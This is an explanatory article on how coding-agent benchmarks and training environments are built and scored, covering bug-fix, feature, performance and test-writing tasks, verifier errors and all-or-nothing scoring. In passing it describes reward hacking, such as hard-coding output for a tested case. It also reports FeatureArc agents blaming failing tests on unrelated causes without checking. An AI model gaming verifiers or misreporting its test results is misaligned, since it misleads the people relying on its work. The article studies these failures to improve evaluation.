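# Coding-agent tasks beyond bug fixing: features, performance, refactoring, migration, new software and tests

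## How a repository becomes a task, and why each kind of change needs its own check

A coding agent is a large language model connected to tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. It works inside a repository, which holds a software project's source code, tests and documentation, along with the history of every change to them. The agent gets a request in ordinary language, looks through the files, tries things out, and produces a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove. The software around the model presents the tools and retains the context. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026) call this software the scaffold in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, and they evaluate each model together with its scaffold.

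People who build coding agents want to know how often the agents' patches are right, but nobody can read many thousands of patches by hand, so they build environments. An environment is a runnable copy of a repository at one moment in its history, with a task statement and a verifier that scores the agent's result. The copy usually sits in a Docker container, a sealed package with the code and the exact versions of everything it needs to run. The verifier may be a set of tests, a timing script, a written list of criteria (a rubric), a second model acting as judge, or a mix of these.

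The same environment can measure a finished model or train a new one. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, often several times, and the verifier scores each attempt. The training algorithm then makes the steps in higher-scoring attempts more likely, without showing the model a correct answer. In rejection sampling, which is simpler, developers keep the attempts that pass and train the model to imitate them. Both methods depend on an accurate verifier, because the model also learns from the verifier's wrong scores.

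### One bug fix, from report to score

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern that most later environments follow. Its tasks come from GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Users report problems there by opening issues, and developers propose solutions in pull requests, which maintainers can merge into the project. A merged pull request that resolves an issue and also edits the tests supplies nearly everything an environment needs.

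In an invented example, a small library has a function that splits a list into pages. It computes the number of pages by whole-number division, so 25 items at ten per page make two pages and the last five items disappear. A user reports the bug, and a maintainer changes the division to round up and adds a test that 25 items make three pages, with five items on the last. The project already has one test that 20 items make two pages and another that an empty list makes none.

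To turn this into a task, environment builders install the code from before the fix, add the new test and run all the tests. Then they apply the maintainer's code change and run the tests again. The 25-item test fails in the first run and passes in the second, so it is a fail-to-pass test. The other two pass both times, so they are pass-to-pass tests, which check that existing behavior still works. The maintainer's change is called the reference patch, or the gold patch in much of the literature. The second run proves that the task has at least one solution the verifier accepts.

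The agent receives the issue and the old code but not the new test, which is therefore called a hidden test. The evaluation software then applies the agent's patch, runs all the tests, and counts the task as solved only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passes. SWE-bench gives no partial credit and counts a test missing from the log as a failure. Suppose the agent just adds one to every page count. The 25-item test now passes, but 20 items also produce three pages, the last one empty. A pass-to-pass test therefore fails, and the agent scores zero on the task.

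Few pull requests pass these filters. Jimenez and colleagues began with 93,139 pull requests from 12 Python projects. Of these, 11,407 were merged, resolved an issue and added or changed tests, and 2,294 remained after installation and the two test runs. The resulting tasks are mostly small. The average reference patch changes 32.8 lines in 1.7 files, and the median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

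### When the check is wrong

A wrong solution can pass a single fail-to-pass test. An agent could repair the paging function by rounding to the nearest whole number, with halves going up. Then 25 items give 2.5, which rounds to three pages, and 20 items still give two, so every test passes. But 21 items give 2.1, which rounds to two pages, and the last item disappears, which is the bug the user reported. This is a false accept, meaning a wrong or incomplete solution that the verifier passes. A cruder fix would return three correct pages only when the list has exactly 25 items. That is reward hacking, or raising the score without doing the task, and hiding the tests makes it harder. Shayanfar and colleagues therefore use "resolved" to mean only that the benchmark accepted a run, which leaves open whether maintainers would accept the patch.

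The opposite mistake is a false reject, in which the verifier rejects a correct solution. Suppose the user had also asked for an error when the page size is zero, and the maintainer's test compares the error message word for word. An agent that raises the error in slightly different words has done what the user wanted but fails the test. It could not have known the expected wording, because the issue never gave it.

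People can remove some of these tasks by reading them. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) describes how software engineers screened tasks for SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset that became the standard, and removed those with underspecified issues or overly restrictive tests. Later benchmarks have the same problem. *One to More, More to One* (2026) excludes 113 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a more varied collection, because of defects in specification and grading, and because some reference patches failed when rerun. Without a working reference patch, there is no proof that the task can be solved.

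In training, a false accept rewards rounding to the nearest number, and the model will do more of it. A false reject penalizes sound work, and if every attempt at a task fails for that reason, the model can't learn anything from the scores. A container crash also looks like failure, although the agent did nothing wrong. *GLM-5* (2026), a report by Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University on the model of that name, describes a training system that records why each attempt failed and drops those ended by a crash. When the algorithm compares a group of attempts at the same task, the system replaces the dropped attempts with copies of valid ones if more than half the group is left, and otherwise discards the whole group.

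### How much of the early material was bug fixing

Most of SWE-bench is bug fixing, though estimates of the exact share vary. Jimenez and colleagues counted the tags that maintainers had put on the issues behind SWE-bench and found 442 for bugs, 39 for regressions (things that used to work) and 167 for features. Most of the other 1,641 tags, such as "help wanted" or "Easy", don't indicate the type of change. Features account for about a quarter of the bug, regression and feature tags combined. In *FeatureBench*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the share of feature requests a little lower, at about 18 to 22% of SWE-bench's tasks.

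The smaller subsets contain an even larger share of bug fixes. SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 tasks for cheaper evaluation, focuses on functional bug fixes by design, and *One to More, More to One* labels 87.0% of SWE-bench Verified as bug fixes, against 47.3% of SWE-bench Pro. One of the original filters probably contributed. SWE-bench excludes tasks whose tests call functions or classes that the reference patch introduces, since an agent cannot guess their names, and new features introduce new names more often than bug fixes do.

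These percentages are less precise than their decimals suggest. *SWE-Compass* (2025) sorted 2,480 tasks from five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and labelled them all bug fixes, although its scheme had two labels for feature work. That is hard to reconcile with the 47.3% figure for Pro. Part of the difficulty is that one change often serves several purposes, so anyone choosing a single label must decide which purpose was the main one. In *SWE-Bench ProMax* (2026), a benchmark of large refactoring tasks (changes to the structure of code), a model gave each task as many labels as fitted it. Refactoring cleanup applied to 66.5% of the tasks, new features to 43.5% and bug fixes to 41.2%.

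Shayanfar and colleagues at least used the same method for all five benchmarks they studied. A language model labeled the 2,487 tasks under Conventional Commits, a scheme in which developers mark each change with a word such as "fix" or "feat". Fixes are the most common type in SWE-bench Verified and in SWE-Gym Lite, a subset of a training collection built in the same way. Features are the most common in FEA-Bench, FeatBench and FeatureBench, which were designed to collect them.

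Measuring the reference patches gave a more useful result. The measures were how widely a patch spreads over the repository, how much it adds relative to what it removes, and how central the affected code is, judged by its dependencies, recent history and complexity. Every pair of benchmarks differed on at least two of these three measures, even when both had the same dominant label. The selection rules explain some of this. FEA-Bench includes pull requests that add components such as functions or classes, while FeatBench includes only those that modify existing functions without adding or deleting any. A high score on "features" in one is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent would do on the other.

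Collections outside Python can have a more even mix of task types. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) presents 500 tasks from Rust projects; 52% of the tasks are bug fixes and 27% are features.

### Sorting pull requests by type

In January, MiniMax (2026), the Chinese company behind the M2 models, described how it turns pull requests into training tasks, including those that are not bug fixes. Its pipeline keeps merged pull requests that come with relevant tests. An agent then tries to build a Docker container for each one, reading the errors and retrying when a build fails. Human experts improve the procedure for languages and library versions where builds keep failing. The pipeline then labels each pull request by type and routes it to a suitable check.

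The standard check for bug fixes uses fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. MiniMax says this check may not apply to features, because the new tests often depend on functions that the old code lacks. For features, it instead extracts the newly added test points and confirms that the reference patch passes them.

Performance changes need a check based on running time. The program gives correct results both before and after the change, so the tests pass either way. MiniMax therefore looks for pass-to-pass tests whose running time shows a stable and significant difference between the old code and the new. The difference must be stable because the same test can take a different time on each run, and a reward based on a single measurement would partly depend on chance.

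Refactoring is also among the tags, but the account includes no method for rewarding it. This is understandable, because a pure refactoring doesn't change behavior, so no behavioral test should go from failing to passing.

A suitable check can still be unfair if the task statement leaves out something the tests require. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the company's later technical paper, describes a validation stage in which a model compares the statement with the tests and adds missing information. In the paging example, the model could add the exact wording of the error message, which would remove that false reject. This makes the task somewhat less realistic, since a user's report would seldom be so complete.

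MiniMax also makes several tasks out of one pull request. It injects further bugs, merges neighboring changes into a longer job, or asks for a code review, which can be verified only approximately because a second model checks it. It also turns bug fixes into test-writing tasks, in which the agent has to write a test that fails on the code before the patch and passes after it. For a pagination bug, a test that 25 items make three pages would succeed, but a test that 20 items make two pages would not if the broken code also passes it.

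MiniMax reports that by the time of its M2.1 model it had more than 10,000 runnable pull requests and more than 140,000 tasks in over ten programming languages. No outside party has confirmed these figures. They work out to roughly 14 tasks per pull request, so much of the task count comes from the conversions. Neither figure measures how many of the tasks score solutions correctly. The company handles applications built from scratch separately, with an agent that operates and grades the finished program.

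*GLM-5* similarly sorts pairs of issues and pull requests into bug fixing, feature implementation, refactoring and others. Its pipeline adds to the task statement any requirements a solution must meet to be consistent with the tests, then extracts fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests from the test logs. The report mentions no separate check for each category. MiniMax both completes the statement and varies the check, whereas GLM-5's published method relies mainly on the statement. The report counts over 10,000 environments from thousands of repositories in nine languages.

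Other kinds of task go beyond what these two pipelines take from pull requests, and some have no reference patch. The table lists the main types. In it, an interface means the names, import paths and signatures that tests or other code use to call an implementation, and an oracle is a trusted source of correct behavior, such as the original program.

| Task | What the agent receives | What the verifier checks |
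|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | Repository and a problem report | Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests |
| Add a feature | Repository and a request, sometimes with the interface | Tests of the new behavior, plus pass-to-pass tests |
| Speed up code | Working code and a target for improvement | Running time, with existing tests still passing |
| Refactor | Working code and a description of the wanted structure | Existing tests; sometimes a separate judgment of quality |
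| Upgrade versions | A project on an old language or library version | Whether the project builds on the new version and passes its tests |
| Port to another language | A working program in the old language | Agreement with the original program as oracle |
| Rebuild software | A specification, documentation or a program to run | Tests, or comparison with an oracle |
| Build an application | A written description | A rubric, often applied by an agent that operates the result |
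| Write tests | Code, with or without a known bug | Whether the tests fail on faulty code and pass on correct code |

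## Features taken from pull requests and documentation changes

Builders can turn a merged feature into a task in much the same way as a merged bug fix, by running the new tests before and after the maintainer's patch. But they must first decide which pull requests count as features. They must also decide how much of the maintainer's design to reveal, because the tests call the new code by names the maintainer chose.

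### Three definitions of a feature

In *FEA-Bench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) define a feature as a change that adds functions or classes. They started with a list of 8,000 popular Python packages and kept about 600 that had a license and more than 1,000 pull requests. They then installed each package in the standard way, tried the tests from 20 of its pull requests, and dropped it if none ran. The remaining packages and projects from SWE-bench made up a final set of 119 repositories.

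A parser then compared the code before and after each pull request and listed the new functions and classes. A pull request stayed in the dataset if these made up more than a quarter of the edited lines and GPT-4o classed it as a new feature based on its description. After the test runs, 1,401 tasks from 83 repositories remained. The average reference patch edits 128.5 lines, about 41 of them outside the new functions and classes, so the agent has to connect the new code to the old as well as write it.

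The best published score on FEA-Bench is about 10%, set by DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025. Each model received a selection of files and wrote its edits in one go, without running anything, so the score doesn't measure how well agents perform. In one of the main settings, more than a quarter of DeepSeek-R1's edits failed to apply to the repository. The model solved 19% of the tasks that add one function and 5% of those that add three or more.

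Between April and June 2026, Shayanfar and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 as a full agent on FEA-Bench and four other benchmarks. It solved 1,083 of the 2,487 tasks, or 44%. FEA-Bench supplied 1,401 of the 2,487. If Opus 4.6 had solved only 10% of the FEA-Bench tasks, it would have needed to solve about 87% of the others, which is hard to believe. The old FEA-Bench score almost certainly understates what current agents can do.

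FeatBench has 156 tasks, each of which adds a feature only by changing existing functions, for instance by giving one a new option. A language model rewrites the information in the pull request as a request with no implementation hints. Shayanfar and colleagues compared the code added and removed in different collections, and FeatBench fell into the same group as the bug-fixing collection SWE-Gym Lite, which suggests that its edits look much like repairs even though they add features.

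In *Doc2Feat-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), first called NoCode-bench, the agent reads the maintainer's changes to the documentation and has to write the matching code. The team found features through release notes, where developers label each change themselves. Ten of the 12 SWE-bench projects label features this way, which gave 3,263 pull requests. Of these, 1,571 changed code, tests and documentation and met the cutoff date, and 634 remained after the test runs. The team also masked pull-request numbers and links because these could help a model recall or look up the original change.

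Documentation describes what users will see, so it seldom reveals how the code works. It can also leave out necessary details. One scikit-learn entry said only that the clustering method Birch now accepts `None` as its number of clusters, not what Birch should do in that case. Jiang and colleagues had annotators review 238 tasks, kept 114 as a verified subset, and removed the rest for unclear requests, poor tests or other serious defects.

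The best agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold, solved 37.72% of the tasks in the verified subset, compared with 69.60% on SWE-bench. It solved 52% of the tasks whose reference patch changes a single file and 21% of the rest. The reference patches are much larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, averaging 179 lines against 14. These are 2025 models, and some of the failures had little to do with features. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored zero in OpenHands, largely because it didn't produce valid tool calls.

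Jiang and colleagues also read 160 failed attempts. In 39% of them, the agent built the new feature by directly changing the code of an existing one. One task was to add an option to hide the header lines in the output of Pylint, a program that checks Python code. The maintainer had added a new class for this output, whereas DeepSeek-V3 changed an existing class that other output depended on. Its patch passed every fail-to-pass test but broke many pass-to-pass tests, so without the pass-to-pass tests it would have counted as a success. In about 8% of the attempts, the documentation didn't cover invalid input and the agent handled it differently from the developers, so those failures are harder to blame on the agent.

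### A correct feature under the wrong name

Suppose users of the paging library from the earlier example want a short label under each page, such as "21 to 25 of 25". The maintainer writes a function, `range_label`, in a new file, `labels.py`. She adds a test for it to the file that already holds the 20-item and empty-list tests. That file now begins by importing `range_label`.

The builders run the three tests on the old code. Python can't find `range_label`, so it stops at the import and runs none of them. All three count as failures, although paging still works. They all pass with the reference patch in place, so by the usual rule they are fail-to-pass tests, even though two of them have nothing to do with labels.

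Now suppose an agent writes the feature. Its code produces exactly the right text, but the function is named `page_summary` and is in `summary.py`. The import fails again, so all three tests fail and the agent scores zero. This is a false reject, and the agent could not have avoided it from the users' request alone.

Tests can also give credit to an agent that hasn't built the feature. If the agent creates an empty function called `range_label`, the import works again and the two old tests pass. A verifier that gave credit for each test would award this empty function two-thirds of the marks. Under the all-or-nothing rule it fails, but only because the third test checks the text. Some real tests have no such check. Among the tasks that Jiang and colleagues' annotators rejected because of their tests, 22% had test changes that mainly updated names or imports and never checked the new behavior.

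SWE-bench avoided the problem by leaving out tasks that show import errors or similar missing-name errors before the reference patch. The same rule would remove 276 of the 634 tasks (44%) in Doc2Feat-Bench, which keeps them. FEA-Bench also keeps such tasks, because a pull request that adds functions will nearly always cause these errors.

### What the remedies give away

The most direct remedy is to tell the agent the interface. In FEA-Bench, Li and colleagues give the agent the signature (name and parameters) of every new function and class, and in one setting its documentation too. They also always include the files where the new code belongs. In the paging example, the agent would know that the feature is one function in `labels.py` and what that function takes. It would no longer have to decide how to divide the work or where to put the code, which is a large part of designing a feature.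 Zhou and colleagues also specify the interface in FeatureBench, where they create tasks by removing features from finished code.

Jiang and colleagues give the agent less information. Their program lists the names that are new in both the tests and the reference code, then drops any that the documentation already mentions. The remaining names are "identifier hints", which evaluators can add to the request or leave out. The agent learns that something must be called `range_label`, for example, but not what arguments it takes or what it returns. Scores obtained with the hints aren't comparable to scores obtained without them.

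None of these benchmarks isolates how much being given the interface helps an agent. Li and colleagues compared signatures alone with signatures plus documentation, and DeepSeek-R1's score rose only from 8.35% to 9.92% when it also saw the files that the reference patch edits, but it had the names in both cases. Shayanfar and colleagues found that Opus 4.6's successful patches were larger than the reference patches on FeatBench, which gives no hints, and about the same size on FEA-Bench, which does. Hints may well narrow the agent's choices, but the two benchmarks also differ in their repositories and kinds of change, so this comparison doesn't show whether they do.

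Another remedy is to rewrite the description so that it covers what the tests require, as MiniMax does. But a model that rewrites it from the whole pull request has access to the solution and may reveal part of it. Rewriting also solves the naming problem only if the new request contains the names. FeatBench's requests deliberately omit implementation hints, so they depend on another remedy.

The remedy that reveals the least about the design is to test only through functions that already exist. If the maintainer had added the label to the output of the existing paging function, the tests would import nothing new, and the agent could organize its code however it liked. A request for a new option would still have to include the option's name. The drawback is that this approach excludes features that need a new public function, which are the ones FEA-Bench was designed to collect.

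### Showing the tests and scoring the reasoning

*RACE-Bench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest by giving the agent the fail-to-pass tests themselves. The agent sees the names, import paths and expected results, and it can run the tests without limit. Only the pass-to-pass tests stay hidden. Showing the tests removes the naming problem, but no hidden test then checks the new behavior, so code written just to satisfy the visible examples could pass. GPT-5.5 also compared the visible tests with the feature requests and rated them insufficient for 29 of the 528 tasks.

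The tasks come from the same 12 Python projects as SWE-bench. Liu and colleagues found 14,333 merged pull requests that changed tests and linked to an issue. A model sorted them by purpose and people rechecked the candidates, which left 2,931 features. The test runs reduced these to 580, and a final audit reduced them to 528.

Changing only the scaffold raised the share of tasks that DeepSeek V3.2 solved from 29% with AutoCodeRover to 53% with TraeAgent and 70% with mini-SWE-Agent. TraeAgent failed some tasks because it opened interactive programs it couldn't exit, so its run hung before it produced a usable patch.

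RACE-Bench also scores the agent's reasoning from the request to the patch. The reference for this lists the concepts in the request, the goal, the files to change, the functions to change, and the implementation steps. For the paging label, it would include the goal of showing the range, the file `labels.py`, the function `range_label`, and a step that introduces a new capability.

Liu and colleagues derive most of this from the maintainer's patch. They count a file as necessary if removing its changes makes a test fail. A parser lists the functions, and a model describes their purpose and arranges the steps. Another model call summarizes the agent's log under the same five headings, and the evaluators compare the two outlines.

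By this measure, agents understand requests well but plan less well. mini-SWE-Agent scored 9.25 out of 10 for understanding the goal. It covered 89% of the necessary files, 75% of the necessary functions and 45% of the steps. Across the three agents, patches that applied but failed the tests covered 35.7% less of the reference than successful ones, and contained 94.1% more content that wasn't in the reference. Goal scores barely differed between the two groups, so misunderstanding the request doesn't explain most failures.

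There are two reasons to read these scores cautiously. When a patch applies, the evaluators fill in the files, functions and steps from the patch itself, so the scores partly measure how closely the patch resembles the maintainer's. Even successful patches covered only 52 to 57% of the reference steps. In a sample of 457 successful runs, 127 departed from the reference. GPT-5.5 judged 89 of those to be real alternatives, but no person checked its judgments. In one pytest task, the agent passed timing data through an existing mechanism, whereas the maintainer had changed a constructor.

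A training reward for matching the reference would therefore penalize some good solutions. The scores seem more useful for finding weak points. Liu and colleagues noticed from them that TraeAgent often began editing at the first plausible file. When they added a separate file-search stage, TraeAgent solved four of 16 tasks it had failed, but it also failed some of ten tasks it had previously solved.

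### Building on one's own earlier code

All of these tasks end after one request, but developers usually keep extending a feature, and each extension depends on the code before it. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around such sequences. Most of the team works at Tencent, and one of the ten models they tested is Tencent's own Hunyuan 4 Preview.

FeatureArc describes four levels of delegation, according to how much the user helps when a stage fails. At L1 the user tells the agent how to fix it, and at L2 the user points out the failing behavior. At L3 the user says only whether the stage passed. At L4 the user gives the next specification and says nothing about earlier work. FeatureArc tests L4, where the agent has to find its own mistakes.

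In one task, the first stage adds a command that starts a run and returns its identifier. The second uses that command in a new one that starts a run and waits for it to finish. The third lets the feature accept files. The team took the stages from the repository's history. It had earlier tried splitting a single request into stages, but those hardly depended on one another.

Their software links commits (recorded changes to the repository) that share code, files or imports, and searches these links for chains of related changes. A language model reads the code and tests for each chain and keeps the chain only if every stage extends the same visible feature. The builders then remove all the feature's changes from the finished code to get the starting point, and add them back one stage at a time. This lets them run tests before and after each stage to find that stage's own fail-to-pass and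 pass-to-pass tests. Another set of tests checks the whole feature at the end.

To deal with the naming problem, a model reads each stage's patch and fail-to-pass tests and writes a requirements document and an interface contract. The contract lists the names, signatures, constants and error messages the agent needs. The team sampled 100 candidates and removed the defective or unsuitable ones, leaving 73 tasks with 263 stages in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Go. The agent works through each task in one continuous session. Hidden tests run after every stage, but the agent never sees the results, and its code carries over to the next stage whether or not it works.

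Across the ten agents, 62.7% of runs passed the first stage and 28.5% produced a complete working feature. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, passing the first stage in 83.6% of runs and completing the feature in 49.3%. GPT-6 Astra came second on complete features, with 67.1% and 37.0%. On tasks with five or more stages, 1.5% of runs succeeded.

Most of the drop from 62.7% to 28.5% comes from having to pass several stages in a row. An agent that has passed all earlier stages passes the next one about 70% of the time, and this rate doesn't fall in later stages. An average task has 3.6 stages. Multiplying 62.7% by 70% for each of the 2.6 stages after the first gives about 25%, close to the observed 28.5%.

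Agents rarely recover from a failed stage. They passed the next stage's fail-to-pass tests 70.2% of the time after passing a stage, but only 22.6% of the time after failing one. Weaker agents and harder tasks could explain part of that gap, but when Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same task, the rates were still 72.6% and 29.0%. Of the 525 runs with a failed stage, 14 ended with a working feature.

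In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent didn't notice the earlier error. Three models judged this from the logs, and a human reviewer agreed with them on 56 of 60 sampled stages. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so detecting errors seems to be a bigger obstacle than repairing them.

The agents' own tests barely predicted whether their code would pass the hidden fail-to-pass tests. The agent's last test passed in about 74% of stages, but only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. In 321 of the 367 stages where the last test failed, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it, but it had checked this by running the same test on the earlier code in only 23 of them.

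Agents made naming errors even with a written contract. In 228 of the 1,304 stages that failed their fail-to-pass tests, the agent's code kept the hidden tests from compiling, and 61% of those cases involved missing names, wrong types or duplicate declarations. About three-quarters of the missing names were in the specification for that stage or an earlier one. Because the agent had been given those names, the resulting failures are ordinary failures, not false rejects.

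Wang and colleagues also checked whether the hidden tests required anything that the specifications and existing code didn't support. They took 60 stages in which the agent had tested every stated criterion and its own tests passed, but the hidden tests failed. In 34 of them, a specification explicitly stated the first expectation that the agent missed. In 12, that expectation followed from the specifications, and in 14, from the existing code. All 60 expectations therefore had support, although a single author made all the judgments.

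## FeatureBench and features removed from working code

In FeatureBench, Zhou and colleagues take a finished Python repository, pick a test file, delete the code that makes its tests pass, and ask the agent to put the feature back. FeatureArc also starts from a finished repository, but it removes a feature's commits, whereas FeatureBench doesn't use the commit history. Features often grow over several pull requests that nobody labeled or linked, so FeatureBench can capture features that a search through pull requests would miss. The only manual step is writing the installation commands for each repository, which takes about three minutes.

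### Deciding what to remove

The software has to determine which code belongs to the feature, because deleting too little leaves part of the answer in the repository and deleting too much breaks other features.

The software first runs the test files in the finished repository and keeps those in which every test passes. Each of these files can become the target of a task, with its tests as the fail-to-pass tests. During the runs, Python's built-in tracing records which functions call which. The software turns this record into a dependency graph that links each function to the functions it calls.

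A language model then reads the target test file and separates the functions under test from imported helpers. The software chooses up to five other test files that don't test the same functions and uses their tests as the pass-to-pass tests. It then traces function calls, starting from the functions under test. If the pass-to-pass tests also ran a function, the software keeps that function and doesn't follow its calls. Otherwise, the software marks the function for removal and checks the functions called from it.

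In a finished version of the paging library, the target file tests the label function, `range_label`. The pass-to-pass file tests `split_items`, which divides a list into pages.

| Function | Calls | Do the paging tests run it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `range_label` | `page_bounds`, `format_label` | No | Removed |
| `page_bounds` | `count_pages` | No | Removed |
| `format_label` | None | No | Removed |
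| `count_pages` | `check_size` | Yes | Stays |
| `check_size` | None | Yes | Stays |
| `split_items` | `count_pages` | Yes | Stays |

The search starts at `range_label`, which the paging tests never run, so the software removes it and the two functions it calls. `page_bounds` calls `count_pages`, but the paging tests need `count_pages`, so the software keeps it and the search stops there. The search never reaches `check_size` or `split_items`.

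The software then checks that the paging tests still pass and the label tests fail without the three functions, and that all the tests pass once the functions are restored. In their main description, Zhou and colleagues require every target test to fail when the code is removed. In their appendix, they require only that the share of passing tests stay below a threshold, which a sample configuration sets at 30%.

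This protects other features only if the chosen test files use them. Suppose the library can also export its pages to a spreadsheet, using `format_label`. If the exporter's tests aren't among the five files, the software deletes `format_label` and the agent starts with a broken exporter. No test in those files would detect the problem.

The language model also makes mistakes when it sorts the imports. Experts checked its work on all 605 imports in a 30-task subset, and the published rates imply that it found 141 of the 158 objects under test and wrongly included 33 others. A missed object can leave part of the feature in the repository. A helper included by mistake can lead to the deletion of code the tests need, although the software checks for this and reconsiders the choice if too few other test files qualify.

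### What the agent receives

At Level 1, the agent gets the repository without the feature or its test file and has to extend the existing code. At Level 2, it gets no repository and writes the feature as a separate package, which the evaluators install and test.

At both levels, the task statement avoids the naming problem by giving the signature, import path and expected behavior of everything the tests call directly. The agent would have to write `range_label` in `labels.py`, but could replace `page_bounds` and `format_label` with anything that works. The statements average about 4,800 words at Level 1, compared with 195 in SWE-bench.

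Zhou and colleagues tested how much the interface helps by removing it from the tasks in the 30-task lite set. The share of tasks solved fell from 10.0% to 3.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 20.0% to 16.7% for GPT-5.1-Codex. These are losses of two tasks and one task, too few to estimate the size of the effect with much confidence.

Showing the agents the hidden tests made a much larger difference, raising Gemini 3 Pro's score to 60.0% and GPT-5.1-Codex's to 63.3%. The agents may have run the tests and fixed what failed, or they may have found details in the tests that were missing from the descriptions. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but it casts doubt on Zhou and colleagues' claim that their descriptions guarantee that a correct implementation will pass.

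### Many tests passed, few features finished

The pipeline produced 3,825 environments from 24 repositories. The benchmark uses 200 of them, each with more than 100 lines to write, at least ten target test cases, and a test file first committed after May 2022. Level 1 tasks average 790 lines of removed code across about 16 files.

In the February 2026 results, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code resolved 11.0% of the 200 tasks. With OpenHands as the scaffold, the model resolved 5.2% of the tasks from repositories that also appear in SWE-bench, compared with 74.4% on SWE-bench Verified. The choice of repositories therefore doesn't explain the difference between the benchmarks.

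Zhou and colleagues consider Level 2 substantially harder, but the evidence is limited. The published percentages are consistent with 166 tasks at Level 1 and 34 at Level 2, so the best Level 2 score, 8.8%, means three solved tasks. Three of the seven combinations of model and scaffold scored higher at Level 2 than at Level 1.

Zhou and colleagues added newer models to their leaderboard in May 2026, but only on the lite set, which is easier than the full set. The table gives the average share of target tests passed and the share of tasks resolved.

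| Model and scaffold | Tasks | Tests passed | Tasks resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code | Full, 200 | 43.3% | 11.0% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex, Codex | Full, 200 | 41.7% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, OpenHands | Full, 200 | 45.5% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, OpenHands | Lite, 30 | 67.2% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, OpenHands | Lite, 30 | 69.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenHands | Lite, 30 | 59.6% | 26.7% |
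| GPT-5.5, OpenHands | Lite, 30 | 69.8% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, OpenHands | Lite, 30 | 78.2% | 46.7% |

On the same set of tasks and with the same scaffold, Opus 4.5 resolved six tasks and Opus 4.7 resolved 14. SWE-bench Verified, meanwhile, leaves little room to measure further improvement, since Claude Opus 5 scored 97.00% in September, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026).

The gap between the last two columns comes from all-or-nothing scoring. The average Level 1 task has about 63 target test cases. If an agent had a 98% chance of passing each one independently, it would pass all 63 only 28% of the time. Real tests aren't independent, since one mistake can fail many of them, but near misses happen. On tasks from trl, a library for training language models, Opus 4.5 in OpenHands passed 97.9% of the target tests but resolved none of the tasks.

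Newer models show a similar gap on SlopCodeBench, a benchmark run by Snorkel AI that divides 36 problems into 196 checkpoints. At its highest listed effort setting, GPT-6 Astra solves 69.4% of the checkpoints by the most lenient count and 16.3% by the strictest.

### Whether to reward partial success

All-or-nothing scoring can leave a training algorithm with little to learn from. If it compares eight attempts at each task, and each attempt has an 11% chance of success, all eight would fail about 39% of the time. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which raises that figure.

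Giving credit for each passing test would separate some of these attempts, but the number of passing tests is a poor measure of how close a feature is to finished. On tasks from accelerate, another machine-learning library, Opus 4.5 passed 92.3% of the target tests in Claude Code and none in OpenHands, and it resolved none of the tasks in either. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but one bad import could account for it, as in the earlier label example. Two patches that are almost equally close to correct can therefore get very different scores.

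Agents may also get some credit for tests that pass without their code, because the looser rule in the appendix allows up to 30% of the target tests to pass before the agent writes anything. Six of the seven combinations of model and scaffold scored exactly 25.0% on the Python type checker mypy, and six scored exactly 3.8% on the packaging tool hatch. Tests that pass without the feature would produce this pattern, but very easy tests could produce it too.

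FeatureBench's passed rate also ignores the pass-to-pass tests, so an agent trained only on that rate would not be penalized for breaking the paging code while adding labels. A higher passed rate doesn't always mean more finished features. On the lite set, Opus 4.6 passed more tests than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but resolved two fewer tasks.

One alternative is to keep the all-or-nothing reward and choose tasks of suitable difficulty. *LegoEnv* (2026), which trains agents to use software tools, draws mainly on tasks that a teacher model solved in one to six of eight attempts. The average reward on the largest group of tasks rose from 0.48 to 0.56 during training. But selecting feature tasks this way would exclude the hardest ones, at least until the models improve.

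Another approach is to give partial credit only to solutions that meet a minimum standard. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a coding benchmark that adds up weighted criteria but gives zero to any solution with a fault that would make a maintainer refuse to merge it. A similar rule for FeatureBench could require all the pass-to-pass tests to pass, then give credit only for target tests that failed in the starting code. That would remove the free credit for tests that already passed and the incentive to break other features, although one bad import could still reduce the score to zero.

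### Descriptions, test files and remembered code

FeatureBench takes its descriptions from docstrings, the explanations that programmers write inside functions. When a function has none, a language model writes one from the original code, which can give away part of the solution. One generated docstring describes how a function that computes gradients passes the work to its parent class and then filters the results, details that a user asking for the feature would be unlikely to know.

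To check the task descriptions, an experienced engineer revised all 30 in the lite set. Gemini 3 Pro's resolved rate stayed at 10.0%, and GPT-5.1-Codex solved one more task. But GPT-5.1-Codex's share of passing tests rose from 53.9% to 60.2%, so some of the original descriptions may have been unclear. The engineer didn't revise the descriptions of the other 170 tasks.

FeatureBench usually defines a feature by a single test file, but a file may cover half a feature or parts of several. The tracing also records only functions that run during the tests. If the paging library had a second, untested function for shorter labels, that function would stay in the repository, and the agent could learn from it roughly how the missing one worked. Parts of very large features may also remain, because the software stops removing code at a randomly chosen limit between 3,000 and 5,000 lines.

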